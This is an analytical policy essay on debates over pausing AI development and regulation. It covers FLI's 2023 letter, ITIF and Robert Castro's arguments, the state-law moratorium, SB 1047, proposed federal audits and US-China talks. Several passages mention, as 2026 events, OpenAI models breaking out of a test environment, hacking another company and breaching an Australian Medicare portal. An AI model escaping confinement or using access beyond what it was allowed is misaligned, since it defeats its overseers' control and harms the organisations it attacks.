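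OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, whereas no major AI company had heeded FLI's letter. The employees who signed the statement were still a small minority at their companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening, though the staff totals are estimates from LinkedIn.

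The economist Christian Catalini immediately raised the old objection: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories had already allowed for this by asking for tools that would work across countries. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed, feared an international race in which "no nation will win". FLI had given the same reply in 2023. Now it came from someone inside a leading lab, and it had more force because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company a few days earlier.

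"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, as the Center for American Progress reported. He had some grounds for saying so. The following week, China's Foreign Ministry objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. But Bessent was rejecting a pause by the United States alone, which the signatories had not requested. His remark is a good reason not to stop first, but it hardly justifies failing to find out whether China would accept a slowdown that each side could verify.

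The Center thinks China might be interested out of self-preservation. An AI system that escaped control could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party may worry most about a system built by an American lab that is rushing. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders fear, although Xi Jinping has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control.

The US government has also already accepted some delay to American AI. In the summer of 2026, it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI postpone the full release of another, Nolan reported, while Chinese open-weight models faced no such restrictions. These measures delayed releases but not training, so they reduced the US lead less than FLI's pause would have. Still, the officials who imposed them must think some delay is acceptable.

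Bessent has made a better case for keeping the lead. In May he said Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, a country that paused first would lose some bargaining power, so even people who want both countries to slow down should prefer to negotiate before stopping.

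The two governments have since begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its leadership. In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The alert system would help after an accident but would not let either government see what the other was training.

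## What did the groups want instead, and have they kept to it?

In 2023 ITIF wanted governments to enforce existing laws, write narrow rules for particular uses of AI where those laws fell short, and hold off on new rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. ITIF and several trade groups later asked Congress for a ten-year pause on the enforcement of state AI laws. ITIF still opposes pausing AI development, but by June 2026 it was supporting federal transparency duties and outside audits for the most powerful models, which go beyond anything it recommended in 2023.

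### Castro's ten principles

Six weeks before the pause letter, Castro (2023) agreed in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* that limiting harm from AI was important, but warned that badly written rules could delay life-saving technology. He wanted governments to consider industry codes of practice first, because companies can usually write and update them faster than legislators can pass laws.

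If a law was necessary, Castro wanted it to set a standard for results and leave the method to the company. For example, a regulator would make a lender show that its credit-scoring model judged risk accurately for every legally protected group, rather than tell the lender to train the model on diverse data. He also wanted rules to vary by use, so that an AI system that drives a car would face different rules from one that trades stocks, just as hospitals and factories follow different safety rules for blades. Laws on discrimination, product liability and worker safety already apply when a company uses AI, so he often saw no need for new ones. He opposed exemptions for small companies. If a rule was too heavy for them, he wanted legislators to lighten it for everyone.

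This advice is sensible for credit scoring or hiring, but it works much less well for the systems that worried FLI, because a general model can do harm before anyone uses it in a particular sector. The OpenAI agent that escaped confinement and hacked another company was not operating in a sector such as driving or stock trading, so it is hard to say which regulator would have been responsible. A standard for results could cover such a case, but someone would have to test general models against it. Castro praised the federal standards agency for its independent reviews of facial recognition, but did not propose the same for general models.

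### The "tech panic" report

In May, Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, went further and advised policymakers to "hit pause" on all new rules aimed directly at generative AI. They based this on a four-stage cycle that they think public fear of new technology follows:

1. **Trusting Beginnings:** few people know the technology, and fear is low.
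2. **Rising Panic:** critics, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread exaggerated fears.
3. **Deflating Fears:** the public starts using the technology and finds that many of the fears were wrong.
4. **Moving On:** the technology becomes ordinary, and the critics turn to something newer.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and wanted no new rules for it until the fourth. They saw the pause letter as a sign of the panic and called its signatories "alarmists".

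Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and runaway boys. In the 1920s, newspapers ran headlines blaming jazz for murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, said in 1916 that films were largely responsible for a rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, again as home secretary, he told Parliament that the cinema did more to prevent crime than to cause it.

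Grady and Castro show convincingly that people have panicked over harmless things. But if people panic over nearly every new technology, they will panic over the dangerous ones too, so the panic is poor evidence either way. Finding out whether a risk is real requires examining the technology. Their three examples are also a narrow sample. The main fear in each was that new content would corrupt people or put artists out of work, while FLI feared that companies would lose control of their systems. A fairer sample would include leaded gasoline, which American companies kept selling for decades after public health experts warned in the 1920s that it would poison people.

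Grady and Castro concede that some past concerns were legitimate, such as the composer John Philip Sousa's complaint that record makers copied music without paying for it. They don't ask how often past warnings proved right, and they misjudge at least one. They call musicians' fears for their jobs "clearly unfounded" because recordings did not replace live shows. But sound films put thousands of theater musicians out of work within a few years, because a film with a soundtrack needed no orchestra.

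They also point out that society and markets often adapted to new technology in ways that reduced the risks. Some of this happened because worried people demanded it. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, and it lifted the ban only in return for royalties. The musicians might have got nothing if everyone had waited for the panic to pass.

Another problem with the advice to wait is that the last stage begins only after the fears have proved false, so it may never come if a fear is justified. Even when the fears are false, the wait can be very long. Grady and Castro themselves say the panic over books lasted most of a century.

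The Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's AI arm, did not strictly follow the advice. In October 2023, while the public debate was as heated as ever, it welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI. *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (Omaar, 2023) praised the order for giving companies "long-awaited guidance", including advice to watermark AI-generated content. Much of the order was voluntary for companies, but it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

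### Small firms and California's safety bill

On 16 June 2023, Chamber of Progress (2023), the startup group Engine and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council wrote to Congress on behalf of small companies. They complained that Congress had held eight hearings on AI in three months without hearing from a single small AI business. They warned that a federal licensing agency would be "ruinous" for startups and that a pause would give an advantage to big companies that had already built their AI tools.

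The warning about licensing is reasonable, because a small company must spread the cost of a license over fewer sales. The warning about a pause is wrong if it refers to FLI's proposal, which would have let companies with weaker models catch up with OpenAI.

In 2024 Chamber of Progress opposed a measure much milder than a pause. Under California's SB 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Bengio and his fellow Turing Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, as did more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the sponsors' press release in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Chamber of Progress and seven other groups, including the trade group NetChoice and the R Street Institute, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto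 it. They objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that some of the bill's demands "exceed even those of the EU AI Act".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The bill would have let companies keep training while they met its requirements, so the groups could not argue that it halted progress, as they had with FLI's pause. They had to show that the cost of complying would slow companies down.

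### A pause on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a pause on regulation rather than on AI development. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws. A moratorium suspends the states' power to regulate without requiring Congress to pass any rules of its own.

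ITIF supported the moratorium on state AI regulation. In *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, Omaar wrote that the most powerful AI policy available to Congress was "restraint", and herself called the measure a "pause". With over a thousand AI bills before state legislatures that year, she feared that companies would face conflicting rules. In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many state and local business groups made the same argument to the Senate.

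The position of Chamber of Progress is less clear. The group did not sign the U.S. Chamber's letter, but most of the signatories were local chambers of commerce, so its absence is only weak evidence that it disagreed.

Members of both parties opposed the ten-year moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general, who said it would likely be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Amodei thought it was "far too blunt an instrument", although Anthropic was one of the companies state laws would have regulated. A five-year compromise failed, and the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

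Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI". In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), he argued that a moratorium on state AI laws would have given Congress room to write a single national framework, and he asked Congress to try again with a separate bill. NetChoice asked for a "temporary pause" on state rules that November, when Republican leaders were considering another attempt at a moratorium.

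The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) disagreed with critics who called such measures an amnesty for AI companies, saying the companies would still answer to federal regulators and the courts. The Center admitted that Big Tech would benefit but thought startups would too, since the biggest companies can best afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules. That is a good argument for uniform rules but a weaker one for a moratorium, which could have left the country with no AI-specific rules.

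### From a moratorium to federal audits

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) called the order "prudent and justified" while Congress failed to act. He liked its exemptions for areas such as child safety and treated it as a way to press Congress for a law rather than as a substitute for one.

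In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such a law, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft includes mandatory outside audits for developers of frontier models, duties to report to the government, whistleblower protections and possible fines, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

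Maldonado (2026) welcomed the draft in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. She called transparency rules, audits by licensed verifiers and a single federal standard "the right building blocks", but she wanted stronger independent reviews, preemption terms that took account of the states' concerns, and disclosure of more than AI's "most dramatic failure modes". She also wanted the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers to change as the frontier moves, which would help the law keep up with efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1.

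ITIF's position had changed considerably since the *Ten Principles*. Castro had wanted rules to address uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and results rather than processes. The draft regulates the most powerful models whatever their use, and requires their developers to undergo audits. Auditing, certification and oversight of highly capable systems were also among the seven measures in FLI's letter. ITIF therefore now accepted part of what FLI wanted to achieve during a pause, while still rejecting the pause.

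ITIF may have accepted the audits partly in return for limits on state laws. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups agreed that the transparency rules were worthwhile but wanted Congress to pass them separately. In July the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan announced that it would set only a minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would survive. If ITIF supports that version, that will be good evidence that it values the audits for their own sake, because companies could still face different rules in different states.

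### Castro on the superintelligence ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Castro, by then president of ITIF, called the bill "a profound mistake". His reasons closely resemble those he gave against FLI's pause.

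| | March 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Late AI would mean worse health care, less progress on climate change and more accidents | A ban would hold back medicine, science and productivity, and keep costs higher for families |
| China | A pause would let China "gain an advantage" | A ban would let China "gain a decisive lead" |
| Seriousness of the risks | "No evidence" that advanced language models pose an existential risk | Advanced AI raises "real questions", but "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" |
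| Safety work | It can go on alongside development | It should go on alongside development, and Congress should strengthen it |

Castro changed his position most on the risks. He now calls many of the worst ones speculative, which is a weaker claim than saying there is no evidence for them, and he wants policymakers to take the subject seriously. He no longer mentions "doomsday scenarios". The old wording would have been hard to defend given OpenAI's incidents that summer.

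He contrasts benefits that are "already tangible" with risks that are still predictions. That comparison is lopsided because the tangible benefits come from existing systems, while the ban mainly targets future ones, whose benefits are also predictions. His point is stronger if Reason is right that the ban would also cover some of today's AI.

Castro's argument about China applies better to this bill than to FLI's letter. FLI asked every lab in the world to stop for six months, whereas the bill would mainly bind companies in the United States and is not limited to six months. Castro adds that a ban would do nothing "to eliminate the underlying risks", since China would keep developing AI. That is also a reason to seek an agreement with China, but he treats it only as a reason to keep building.

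### Is it inconsistent to pause regulation but not AI?

The case for the moratorium was much like FLI's case for a pause. Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber said a temporary moratorium on state rules would give Congress "breathing room" to write a careful national policy. FLI had wanted six months for labs and policymakers to do similar work.

ITIF's answer is that both of its positions follow from one view of where the greater harm lies. ITIF (2019) called this view the "innovation principle" and contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which anyone who proposes a potentially harmful technology must prove it is safe. Castro argued then that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". If he is right, a pause on AI and a hasty law do the same kind of damage, so it makes sense to oppose the pause and delay the law. ITIF held this view six years before the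 moratorium, so it did not invent it as an excuse.

Wanting one pause and rejecting another therefore doesn't by itself make the groups hypocrites. But their view assumes that late regulation does little harm, which FLI disputes. The moratorium's ten-year length, twenty times that of the pause FLI requested, makes this assumption harder to accept. By December 2026, 17 months after the Senate vote, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects even to three years without state rules, which he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

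The charge of inconsistency is more convincing when it concerns evidence. Castro discounts AI's worst risks because they are speculative, but the industry's figures for the cost of regulation are speculative too. NetChoice's *Congress* described the damage from state laws as "not speculative" and cited a U.S. Chamber warning that rules like Colorado's could mean 713,000 fewer jobs nationwide by 2030. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, expects preemption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster. Both forecasts depend on their makers' assumptions, as forecasts of AI catastrophe do.

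Castro has not said what would change his mind, but a serious, irreversible harm that existing law had failed to prevent would clearly count against the innovation principle. The principle relies on there being time to correct mistakes. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a mild example at most, since its direct effects were minor.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the computer industry's objections, and its effects could show whether strict rules slow AI down. If the state's businesses adopt AI as quickly as those in similar states without such a law, the groups have overstated the harm regulation does. If companies withdraw products from Connecticut or launch them there much later, Castro's view will look stronger.
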